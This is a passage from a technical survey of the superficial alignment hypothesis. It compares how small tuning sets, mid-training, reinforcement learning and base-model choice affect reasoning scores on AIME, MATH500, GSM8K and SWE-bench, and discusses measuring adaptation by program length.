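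Only the last row bears on saturation. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full pool offers no substantial gain, but the AIME result is compatible with a gain of 20 points. The MATH500 result limits the possible gain to about 2 points, though all five tuned models already scored above 90% on that test. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't account for variation between training runs or between random sets of 1,000 examples.

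The small set is much easier to justify as a practical choice, because training on it took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full pool.

### Easy, medium and hard problems

An average score over the 30 AIME 2024 problems can hide a plateau on some problems and steady improvement on others. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the problems into four difficulty levels and tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on up to 20,000 solutions written by DeepSeek R1. They sampled at least eight answers to each problem.

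| Examples | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 78.1% | 58.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
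| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

On the same test, the model's accuracy on medium problems levelled off at about 1,000 training examples, while its accuracy on hard problems kept rising to at least 5,000. Whether accuracy appears to saturate at 1,000 examples therefore depends on how hard the problems are.

The definition of the medium level is partly circular, though. Sun and colleagues defined it as the problems that models tuned on about 1,000 examples, such as LIMO, solve more than half the time, so a large gain on them from 1,000 examples was likely.

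The drop at 100 examples is probably due to short training. Five passes in batches of 32 gave the model only about 16 updates. Du and colleagues gave their model 50 updates at the same learning rate, and 20 examples were enough for a clear gain. Sun and colleagues put the minimum for medium problems at about 500 examples, but longer training might well lower it.

The subject of the examples made little difference. Models tuned on 1,000 solutions from a single branch of mathematics scored between 51.0% (calculus) and 58.6% (geometry), compared with 55.7% for a mixture. The competition had no calculus problems, so calculus examples should have been poor preparation if the examples mainly taught mathematical content. Whatever subject they had trained on, the models also solved medium-difficulty problems in much the same way as R1, according to another model's comparison of solution summaries.

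One of the hard problems shows that training on the small sets did not make models reliable enough to get several steps right in a row. The problem asks for a length in a figure made of a triangle, a circle and two tangents, and Sun and colleagues split it into four steps. LIMO got the first three right in 100%, 87.5% and 87.5% of attempts, but the last in only 25%. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right is the product of these rates, 19%. LIMO solved the full problem in one of eight attempts.

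A larger tuning set can raise such a score by making each step more reliable. If a model's success rate on each of ten steps rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11% to 60%. A model's score on hard problems can therefore rise steeply without the model learning a new method.

### Hundreds of thousands of examples

Sun and colleagues also tested published models under the same conditions as their own. OpenThinker and OpenThinker2 started from the same instruct model as LIMO and s1. The s1.1 model was trained on the same 1,000 questions as s1, but with solutions from DeepSeek R1 instead of Gemini.

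| Model | Tuning examples | Hard problems | All of AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 35.8% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| LIMO | About 800 | 28.1% | 53.8% |
| OpenThinker | About 114,000 | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| OpenThinker2 | About 1,000,000 | 64.6% | 71.7% |

This reverses LIMO's own comparison, in which 800 examples beat 114,000. Ye and colleagues got 50.2% when they tuned on the OpenThoughts data, while the published OpenThinker model scored 64.2% here. Both models had the same starting model and apparently the same data, so differences in training or testing probably explain the 14-point gap. LIMO's comparison is therefore little evidence about whether more data helps.

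The result for s1 was also well below the 50.0% that Muennighoff and colleagues reported. Sun and colleagues suggest that scores based on a single answer to each problem are sometimes too high. They also sampled answers at random, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had the model choose the most likely word each time.

On these figures, increasing the data a thousandfold from 1,000 examples raised the score by about 16 points. That counts against saturation, though the first 1,000 examples had already added 41 points. The models also differ in more than the number of examples. DeepSeek's distilled model, which used 800,000 examples, averaged 64.2%, the same as OpenThinker with a seventh of the data.

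Doubling the number of examples helped more than selecting them carefully, even though the selection was based on the test questions. For each hard problem in the test, Sun and colleagues picked the most similar problems in a large dataset, about 1,000 in total. Tuning on these gave 33.6% on the hard problems, compared with 28.4% for a mixed set of the same size and 38.5% for a mixed set of 2,000.

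None of the larger sets helped with the four extremely hard problems. OpenThinker2 scored zero on them, and R1, which supplied the solutions in most of these sets, solved them in only 9.4% of attempts. A plateau on these problems may therefore come from R1's limits rather than those of the models trained on its solutions.

### Reinforcement learning on few problems

Small sets can also work in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions. One selection method tracks the model's progress on each of 8,523 problems during training and keeps the 1,389 where that progress best matches the model's overall improvement. Training on those gave 32.5% on AIME 2024, more than training on all 8,523, and beat random selection by about 13 points or more. But the method must first train on the full set to choose the smaller one.

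The number of problems is also a poor measure of how much practice a model gets. A run on a single problem, with 1,000 updates and 128 attempts per update, would produce 128,000 scored solutions. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it supplies at most ten bits of information. If such a run improved the model on other problems, the answer could hardly be the reason. The improvement would have to come from abilities the model already had or developed through practice, and that practice is part of post-training.

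### An instruct model as the starting point

LIMO and s1 have a more basic flaw as tests of where reasoning comes from. Both start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was present from pretraining and that their 1,000 examples activated it, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis says. But their experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the developer's post-training, which may have used many worked solutions.

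Du and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. After tuning on 20 solutions, it averaged 17.1%, against 11.7% for the larger reference model. When each model answered 64 times and its most common answer counted, the scores were 27.7% and 16.1%. A small set can therefore work without previous instruction tuning. However, the base model's pretraining and mid-training may have included similar solutions, and the result may not carry over to other base models.

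Putting the same 20 solutions in the base model's prompt gave only 5.4%. This result is less favorable to the hypothesis than those on factual questions and school mathematics, where solved examples in the prompt achieved much of the effect of tuning. But 20 such solutions come to about 70,000 tokens, which may be more than the model can use well, so the low score doesn't prove that tuning added the ability.

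Sampling repeatedly from the untuned model is another way to check whether it already had the ability. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untuned instruct model solved 10 of the 30 AIME problems at least once in eight attempts, while LIMO solved about 26. Tuning clearly extended what the model could do in eight attempts, but with many more attempts the untuned model might also have solved some of those 16 or so extra problems. Sun and colleagues also report that models tuned on 1,000 geometry solutions could solve as many problems as R1, but they gave those models 32 attempts and R1 only eight.

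### Counting tokens and the teacher

A thousand worked solutions can contain far more text than LIMA's thousand examples, which averaged 750 tokens each. Du and colleagues' 50 solutions contain about 172,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of LIMA's total. If LIMO's 800 solutions averaged 6,000 tokens, they would contain 4.8 million tokens, more than six times LIMA's total.

The solutions also depend on work that isn't included in the count. Du and colleagues sampled 512 solutions to each of their 50 problems, or 25,600 in all, to have enough to choose from. LIMO's selection required 32 attempts by a reasoning model at each problem that passed the first filter. The teacher models had also gone through long post-training. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, DeepSeek made R1 using reinforcement learning with millions of samples.

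The effect of the teacher is clearest in s1 and s1.1, because they use the same questions and the same number of examples. Replacing Gemini's solutions with R1's raised the score on AIME 2024 from 35.8% to 56.3% in Sun and colleagues' tests. R1's solutions were correct somewhat more often (63.0% against 53.6%), but Du and colleagues' results with wrong answers suggest that this made little difference. R1's way of reasoning may be a format that brings out knowledge the student already has, but R1 itself learned to reason this way in post-training.

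## Keeping the tuning set fixed and changing the base model

Most of the experiments so far vary the tuning data and keep the base model fixed. Researchers can also tune several base models on the same examples. If a small tuning set only brings out an ability, it should help a lot when earlier training supplied that ability and very little when it did not. If the examples themselves teach the ability, they should help both kinds of model.

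A large difference between base models after the same tuning fits the superficial alignment hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a better-trained model may also learn new things from fewer examples.

### LIMO's examples on an older model

Ye and colleagues tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 solutions as the first version of LIMO. They say it has the same architecture and number of parameters as LIMO's starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but weaker pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. After tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, while LIMO scored 57.1% and 94.8%. They conclude that richer knowledge from pretraining lets a model make better use of a few examples.

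Part of the gap doesn't come from LIMO's examples. Even without them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored higher (16.5% on AIME and 79.4% on MATH500) than Qwen1.5 did with them. Ye and colleagues don't give Qwen1.5's scores before tuning, but it gained at most 10 points on AIME, even if it started at zero. Qwen2.5 gained about 41 points, so the examples had at least four times as much effect on the newer model's AIME score. The MATH500 scores don't support the same conclusion, because Qwen2.5 gained 15 points there, and Qwen1.5 gained more than that if it started below 45%.

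Mathematical pretraining may not explain the whole difference on AIME, because the two models differ in other ways:

- Their developer, Alibaba, post-trained each model separately, and Qwen2.5's post-training may have included more worked solutions.
- The newer model's pretraining data also had better code, which may help with reasoning in many steps.
- LIMO's examples may suit Qwen2.5 better. Ye and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 mathematics model to filter out easy problems, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and models derived from it wrote some of the candidate solutions.
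- The newer model is more likely to have seen the test problems in training.

An experimenter could remove the differences in post-training by tuning the two base models instead. Using solutions from an unrelated model family would make the examples equally unfamiliar to both models.

### Smaller models and other model families

Du and colleagues, after succeeding with 20 solutions on Qwen2.5-32B, tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions on the same sets of 10 to 50 solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model consistently scored below their larger reference model, and the 14-billion-parameter model rose only slightly above it. They conclude that neither model effectively learned to reason at length.

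This result depends partly on the reference model Du and colleagues chose. It has 72 billion parameters and specialises in mathematics, so a model a tenth of its size could improve greatly and still score lower. They also searched for the best learning rate and number of steps only on the 32-billion-parameter model, which did badly at other learning rates. The smaller models may therefore have failed because the settings didn't suit them.

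Varying model size is also a poor way to test the effect of pretraining content. Models in one family usually train on similar data, so comparing models with 7 and 32 billion parameters mostly tests how much a model can learn from that data and use.

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, compared model families as well as sizes. They tuned eight models on LIMO's examples, each with 240 updates at the same learning rate. The table shows six of them.

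| Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.8% | 2.5% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2.5% | 4.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.3% | 15.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 61.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 64.2% | 42.5% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 86.7% | 73.3% | 94.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and on AIME it did about as badly as a Qwen model with less than half its parameters. The amount of mathematics in pretraining doesn't obviously explain this. Ye and colleagues cite Llama 3's 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical data as an example of the rich knowledge that makes tuning on a few examples effective. Llama-3.1-8B is in the same family, yet LIMO's examples did little for it on AIME. The kind of mathematical text may matter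 more than the amount, or Qwen's post-training may have helped. The shared learning rate could also have suited one family better than the other.

The two DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek had already tuned on several hundred thousand of R1's solutions. After the same tuning on LIMO's examples, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model slightly outscored Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all three tests. A strong result from a small tuning set can therefore depend on earlier post-training as well as on pretraining. Experimenters who swap the starting model can't separate the two effects unless they know how each model was trained.

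The choice of starting model can change which tuning set gives better scores. Huang and Guo also tuned the models on 1,000 mathematics examples drawn almost at random from OpenThoughts, a set of more than a million. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored higher on all four tests with these examples than with LIMO's curated ones, including MATH500 (94.8% against 92.0%). The 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on AIME with the OpenThoughts examples but far lower on MATH500 (37.0% against 77.8%).

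After tuning on the random examples, that model also scored only 5% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model probably often failed to finish or to state its answer in the expected form. Testing either model alone would have given a misleading result about the value of curation.

### Changing only the mid-training

In a cleaner design, the experimenter continues training copies of one base model on different data, then tunes every copy on the same small set. The copies share their architecture, size and all earlier training, including any test problems that leaked into it.

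*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this design for software repair. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-72B on about 50, 100 and 150 billion further tokens, largely bug reports and code changes from GitHub. They then tuned each version on the same 2,000 examples of bug fixing and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A fix counts if the corrected program passes the project's own tests. The share of problems fixed on the first attempt rose with each increase in further training.

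The tuning examples were identical, so they can't explain the rise. The researchers had also removed every project in the test from the mid-training data. They did not train a copy on 150 billion tokens of unrelated text, so they could not measure how much of the gain came from longer training alone. However, unrelated text probably would not have helped this much with fixing bugs.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how many examples different starting models needed. Most of their training had taught a fixed procedure, in which the model first names the files to change and then edits them. They now wanted the model to work as an agent, which explores the code, runs tests and decides for itself what to do next. They compared four versions of Qwen2.5-72B:

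- the original base model;
- the model after mid-training;
- the mid-trained model after supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning;
- the fine-tuned model after reinforcement learning.

They tuned each version on nested subsets of 5,016 agent sessions recorded from another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After tuning on 100 sessions, the version that had been through every stage matched the original base model's best first-attempt score, which the base model reached only after tuning on all 5,016.

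The mid-trained version scored lower than the two later ones before any training on agent sessions and after a single update, but it had caught up by 200 sessions. Most of the reduction in the examples needed therefore seems to come from mid-training, and the later stages mainly helped when agent data was extremely scarce. The number of examples is also a poor measure of what tuning contributes, because reaching the same score took 100 sessions or about 5,000, depending on the starting model.

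Mid-training also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, using a small set of mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama gained little and got worse on school mathematics. It tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

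To test whether different earlier training could change this, they trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens of various data mixtures, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Web pages from FineMath-4plus | Marginal gain, and the repetition remained |
| Web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gain |
| MegaMath pages with 10% short worked solutions | No better than the pages alone |
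| MegaMath pages with 10% short solutions and 1% instruction data | Better than without the instruction data, after 200 steps |
| MegaMath pages with 10% long chains of thought | A further large gain, but unstable training |

Both web collections consist of mathematical pages, so the subject alone wasn't enough to prepare the model. Instruction data made up only 1% of the 20 billion tokens, but that is still 200 million tokens, more than 250 times as much text as LIMA's whole tuning set.

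Wang and colleagues then trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens and made three versions of each by training on 20 billion more, with different reasoning data for each version. After reinforcement learning, these models did about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Llama's original failure therefore didn't come from a fixed limit of its architecture or size. The result makes it plausible that similar mid-training of Qwen2.5 explains some of the differences between the families, but this is unproven because Alibaba has not disclosed its data.

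They also noticed that the benefits of mid-training often didn't show in ordinary tests of the base model. Adding worked solutions, for example, barely changed the scores before reinforcement learning. Two base models can therefore have similar scores and still respond very differently to the same tuning, so an experimenter can't rely on benchmark scores alone to match starting models.

### Controlling every stage

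Mid-training experiments on released models still begin with pretraining data that nobody outside the developer can inspect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem from a chain of calculations and could write it as a story about a zoo, a school or some other setting. A problem's difficulty was the number of operations needed to solve it.

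Each training stage used a separate set of problems. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right, so a model got no credit for a lucky guess.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share that models solved on the first attempt but not the share they solved at least once in 128 attempts, so it made existing abilities more reliable without extending them.

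On harder problems, it did extend them. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the share solved within 128 attempts, both for that range and for problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for such a gain:

- pretraining must not already have covered the task heavily;
- the training problems must lie at the edge of what the model can do, so that it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

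They suggest that these conditions explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Studies that found no gain when models were allowed many attempts mostly used ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while studies that found a gain used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

A second experiment kept the reinforcement learning fixed and changed the pretraining data. During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every level of difficulty. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. When it made up 1%, the model could learn to solve even the hardest problems in that setting.

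This study comes about as close as any to the ideal test, because the same post-training succeeded or failed depending on a known change in pretraining. It supports the view that post-training needs something from pretraining to build on. But in the second setting, the models went from two-step problems to 20-step ones during post-training, which is hard to describe as learning a style, even if they had already practised long calculations elsewhere. The necessary exposure was 1% of 10 billion tokens, or 100 million, which is small only compared with the rest of pretraining.

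Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, using problems similar to those used in reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

The main weakness is scale. The models were tiny, they learned only arithmetic stories, and 200,000 samples is not a small tuning set. The results show that the stages can interact this way, but not how much of LIMO's or Kimi-Dev's success this interaction explains.

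### Leaked test problems in Qwen2.5

If Qwen2.5 saw test problems with their answers during pretraining, a small tuning set might only be helping it recall them. The result would look like elicited reasoning, with a large gain from few examples in the newer model and little gain in the older one. This possibility is serious because MATH500 comes from problems published in 2021, and AIME 2024 took place before Qwen2.5's release.

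Huang and Guo infer that leaked problems inflate scores on AIME 2024, because most of the models they list score lower on AIME 2025. The drop is 7.4 points for LIMO, 15.4 for s1.1 and 18.0 for OpenThinker2. They argue that the two competitions are equally difficult, which makes leaks the simplest explanation.

This evidence is weak. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between two scores near 60% has a standard error of about 13 points. Seeing the same gap in many models doesn't help much, because they all answered the same problems, so a slightly harder set in 2025 would lower all their scores. Huang and Guo's table also includes an exception, OpenAI's o1, which scored 74.3% on AIME 2024 and 79.2% on AIME 2025.

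A more direct check is to give the untuned model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the question word for word. Repeating this with questions written after the model's release gives a baseline. If the model can complete the old questions but not the new ones, it has probably memorised the old ones. Failing to complete them would not rule out a leak, since a model may have memorised an answer without the full question.

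Tests released after a model was trained are a good safeguard against exact copies of test problems in its training data. After tuning on LIMO's examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still did much better than the 7-billion-parameter version and Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2025, which it can't have seen in training. Leaked copies of AIME 2024 therefore can't explain all of the difference between starting models. The comparison of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 would be more convincing if Ye and colleagues had also run it on AIME 2025. Separate scores for 2024 and 2025 would also be useful for Du and colleagues' test, which mixes problems from both years.

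New test problems protect against leaks only partly and temporarily. A new competition problem may closely resemble an old one, and a test from 2025 is no longer new for a base model trained on text from 2026. Comparing copies of one base model avoids part of the problem, since they all start with the same leaks. But mid-training could still help a copy recall a leaked answer, so new test problems remain useful.

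### Whether mid-training counts as pretraining

These experiments indicate that much of the performance in LIMO-style results comes from earlier training rather than the small tuning set. It is less clear that this performance comes from pretraining as most people picture it, in which a model learns from text that people wrote for reasons other than training models.

In Kimi-Dev's mid-training, for example, about 50 billion tokens were code changes that Yang and colleagues had rewritten as prompts and responses, using the same templates as in the later stages. The model learned to predict only the response, as in much supervised fine-tuning. Another 20 billion tokens were synthetic reasoning and agent sessions. The model trained on these four times, so they made up more than half of the 150 billion mid-training tokens.

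Some of that synthetic data also came from post-trained models. Yang and colleagues produced about 10 billion tokens of it by tuning Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 2,000 of DeepSeek R1's solutions, having it work out which files needed changing, and keeping the correct attempts. The mid-trained model therefore learned from the outputs of an instruct model trained to imitate a reasoning model.

Even data labelled as web text can include text written by post-trained models. For the larger collection of web pages used in *OctoThinker*, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite poorly structured documents. A base model trained on such pages may learn some of the instruct model's way of explaining mathematics.

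Whether Kimi-Dev supports the hypothesis therefore depends on whether its mid-training counts as pretraining or post-training. If it counts as pretraining, 2,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into one that fixes software, as the hypothesis predicts. If it counts as post-training, the adaptation required about 150 billion tokens, 200,000 times as much text as LIMA's tuning set.

A further experiment could make it matter less whether mid-training is called pretraining or fine-tuning. Researchers could take a checkpoint saved before any mid-training and train three copies of it on equal amounts of different data: one on general text, one on human-written text about the subject, and one on prompts with worked solutions. They would then tune all three on the same series of small sets. If the human-written text prepared a model as well as the worked solutions did, ordinary pretraining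 could plausibly have supplied the ability. If only the worked solutions helped, the developer would mostly have moved fine-tuning to an earlier stage.

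## Measuring the tuning set in bits instead of examples

A thousand examples can be a small tuning set or a fairly large one, since worked solutions are often much longer than chat responses. Counting tokens corrects for length, but not for how much the model can learn from the text. If a base model already gives the next word a high probability, training on that word changes the model very little.

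In information theory, a token that a model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to specify. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. "Paris" after "The capital of France is" takes almost no bits, while an unfamiliar surname might take 20.

The size of a tuning set in bits is the sum of the bits a model needs to encode each token, so it depends on the model as well as on the text. Suppose, for illustration, that LIMA's base model needs an average of 2 bits to encode each of the set's 750,000 tokens. The 1,000 examples then come to 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. A model that predicted the text better would need fewer bits.

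### Defining a task by the shortest program that solves it

In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of program length. They define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring an output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A program's score on the task is its average score over inputs drawn from the distribution.

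The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity for programs that can also use a model's weights, θ. A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task T if C(T, δ | θ) ≤ *b*. For example, if a 5,000-bit program that uses a model's weights solves 70% of school mathematics problems, the model is (5,000, 70%)-adaptable to that task.

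In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model is adaptable to many useful tasks of high complexity with a small *b* and a high δ. This is a form of the threshold reading. The tasks have to be complex without the model, because otherwise a short program would not be evidence about pretraining. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question is short with or without a model.

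The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general procedure can compute either quantity, so researchers can only look for programs that work. The length of any such program is an upper bound on the complexity.

### Prompts, subsets and adapters on one curve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and did not count the length of standard libraries. A program's length is the length of its script plus any data or weights it has to store. They built three kinds of program:

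- A prompt program stores a few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question.
- A tuning program stores a subset of the training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- An adapter program stores the added weights from a method such as LoRA and attaches them to the model.

The programs store text that the model itself has helped compress. Arithmetic coding turns a text into a string of bits about as long as the sum of its −log₂ *p* values. For a tuning program, the model compresses the first batch of examples and trains on it, then the updated model compresses the second batch, and so on. To run the program, a computer starts from the same weights, decompresses the first batch, trains on it, and can then decompress the second. Later batches tend to take fewer bits because the model has learned what the examples look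 like, so doubling the number of examples usually less than doubles the program's length. To save time, the researchers calculated these lengths from the model's probabilities without doing the compression.

They tested subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples, and full datasets, on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval. They then plotted every program by length and score and kept those that no other program matched or beat on both. Along the resulting curve, the programs were mostly prompt programs at the short end, tuning programs in the middle and adapters at the long end. An experiment that varies only the number of tuning examples therefore covers only part of the curve.

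The table shows some of the results for models before mid-training. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | About 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | About 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
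| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | About 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |

Without any adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 BLEU on translation. The first row is strong evidence of elicitation, because the scripts alone take at least 2,080 bits, which leaves under 300 bytes in the program for giving Olmo3-32B information about school mathematics. That is enough to show what an answer should look like, but far too little to teach a model arithmetic. Making the program about 275 times as long added only 6 points.

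### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also drew curves for randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The pretrained versions are the last checkpoints of the first training stage, before mid-training.

Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) did hardly any better than programs of that length. The paper concludes that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets much shorter programs achieve it.

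Part of this change may only reflect information moving from the program into the weights. The post-training data for both models included training examples for IFEval and GSM8K or questions based on them, and a program doesn't need to store examples that the model has already trained on. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They plot the results but don't give the numbers in the text or discuss how much of the change remains.

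Mid-training could also account for some of the difference, because the paper's definitions place it between the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints. Mid-training used 150 billion tokens for Olmo3-7B, including the training on long documents, and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, about 85 times the number of unique tokens in SmolLM3's post-training. A third curve, for a checkpoint saved just after mid-training, would separate the effect of mid-training from that of post-training.

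SmolLM3's best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program in the study brought the pretrained version near 82.8%, even with the full tuning set. The results therefore support the hypothesis for this model only up to a target of about 58% on GSM8K. A better program might reach the higher score from the same pretrained checkpoint, but nobody has shown that one exists.

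### The reply on saturation

Raghavendra and colleagues base their argument on rising scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their own definition includes a target score δ because some tasks may need a great deal of information to reach a very high score.

Their own curves are also evidence against early saturation, since the pretrained models still scored far below their best with programs of 100,000 bits. They even suggest that fully solving GSM8K may take much more information than their longest programs contain. But allowing any target makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

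### Superficial by location or by size

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge by where in the network a change takes place. A model's layers turn the text so far into a vector *h*, and a final matrix W converts this into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W · *h*.

Changing only W can replace one word with another, but it can't alter how the earlier layers relate the words in the text to each other. Chen and colleagues therefore count anything the model can gain from changing only W as superficial.

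They froze the other layers of Llama-2 base models and trained an addition to W to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-Chat, the version Meta had post-trained. They used the chat model's outputs instead of outside answers so that the addition would contain only what post-training had taught. In the table, a harmful response is one that a GPT model gave the worst possible grade.

| Model | GSM8K | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful responses |
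|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| With LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| With a new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| With LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 51% | 82% |
| With a new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the gain in safety but only 53% and 62% of the gain in mathematics. For Mistral-7B, it recovered 25% of the gain in mathematics. In one answer, the adjusted Llama-2 model worked through a bakery bill step by step, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial, especially in safety, but that reasoning also depends on deeper changes.

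A related experiment supports their view of safety. They trained a linear adjustment that takes as input the base model's scores for its most likely next tokens, so it can be attached to other models. An adjustment learned from the 7-billion-parameter chat model cut the 13-billion-parameter base model's rate of harmful responses from 80% to 0%. It also cut the rate from 96% to 8% in a chat model that had stopped refusing harmful requests after further fine-tuning. However, the training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the adjustment might work less well on other kinds of harmful request.

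Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that knowledge can be easy to bring out even if it isn't in the output layer. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and inaccurate compared with the rest of their curve. Output layers are also large; Llama-2-7B's has about 131 million weights, which take up about 260 megabytes at 16 bits each, more than a thousand times the illustrative size of LIMA's tuning set.

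This reply shows that changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' finding, because they asked what kind of change post-training had made, not how briefly that change could be described. A 500-byte prompt can affect the calculations in every layer, so its effect can be deep by their definition and superficial by a definition based on description length.

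But changing the deeper layers doesn't necessarily add a new ability either, since those layers may be applying what they learned in pretraining. The adjusted 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.0%, close to the 14.6% that Yuan and colleagues got from the same base model with eight solved examples in its prompt, so the new output layer may have supplied little more than the format. The chat model's remaining 9 points could come from new mathematical ability or from better use of the ability the base model already had.

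### What program length leaves out

Every length in the study is an upper bound, and some are very loose. The program that gave SmolLM3 its best GSM8K score before post-training was about 50 billion bits long. That is roughly the size of all the model's weights, so the program presumably stores a complete tuned model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest tuning set at only 30 million bits. A program that stored this set and exactly repeated the training would produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. They may have missed this shorter program because they did not try the lowest learning rate used for the full model in their tuning programs.

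The researchers also tried to shorten the programs by combining a few stored examples with a few trained weights, but this did not clearly improve the curve. They say the curve may already be close to the true minimum, or this particular method may not work.

Other training methods may find much shorter programs. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. If the starting model was already an instruct model, the result is comparable to the curves after post-training, where very short programs are less surprising.

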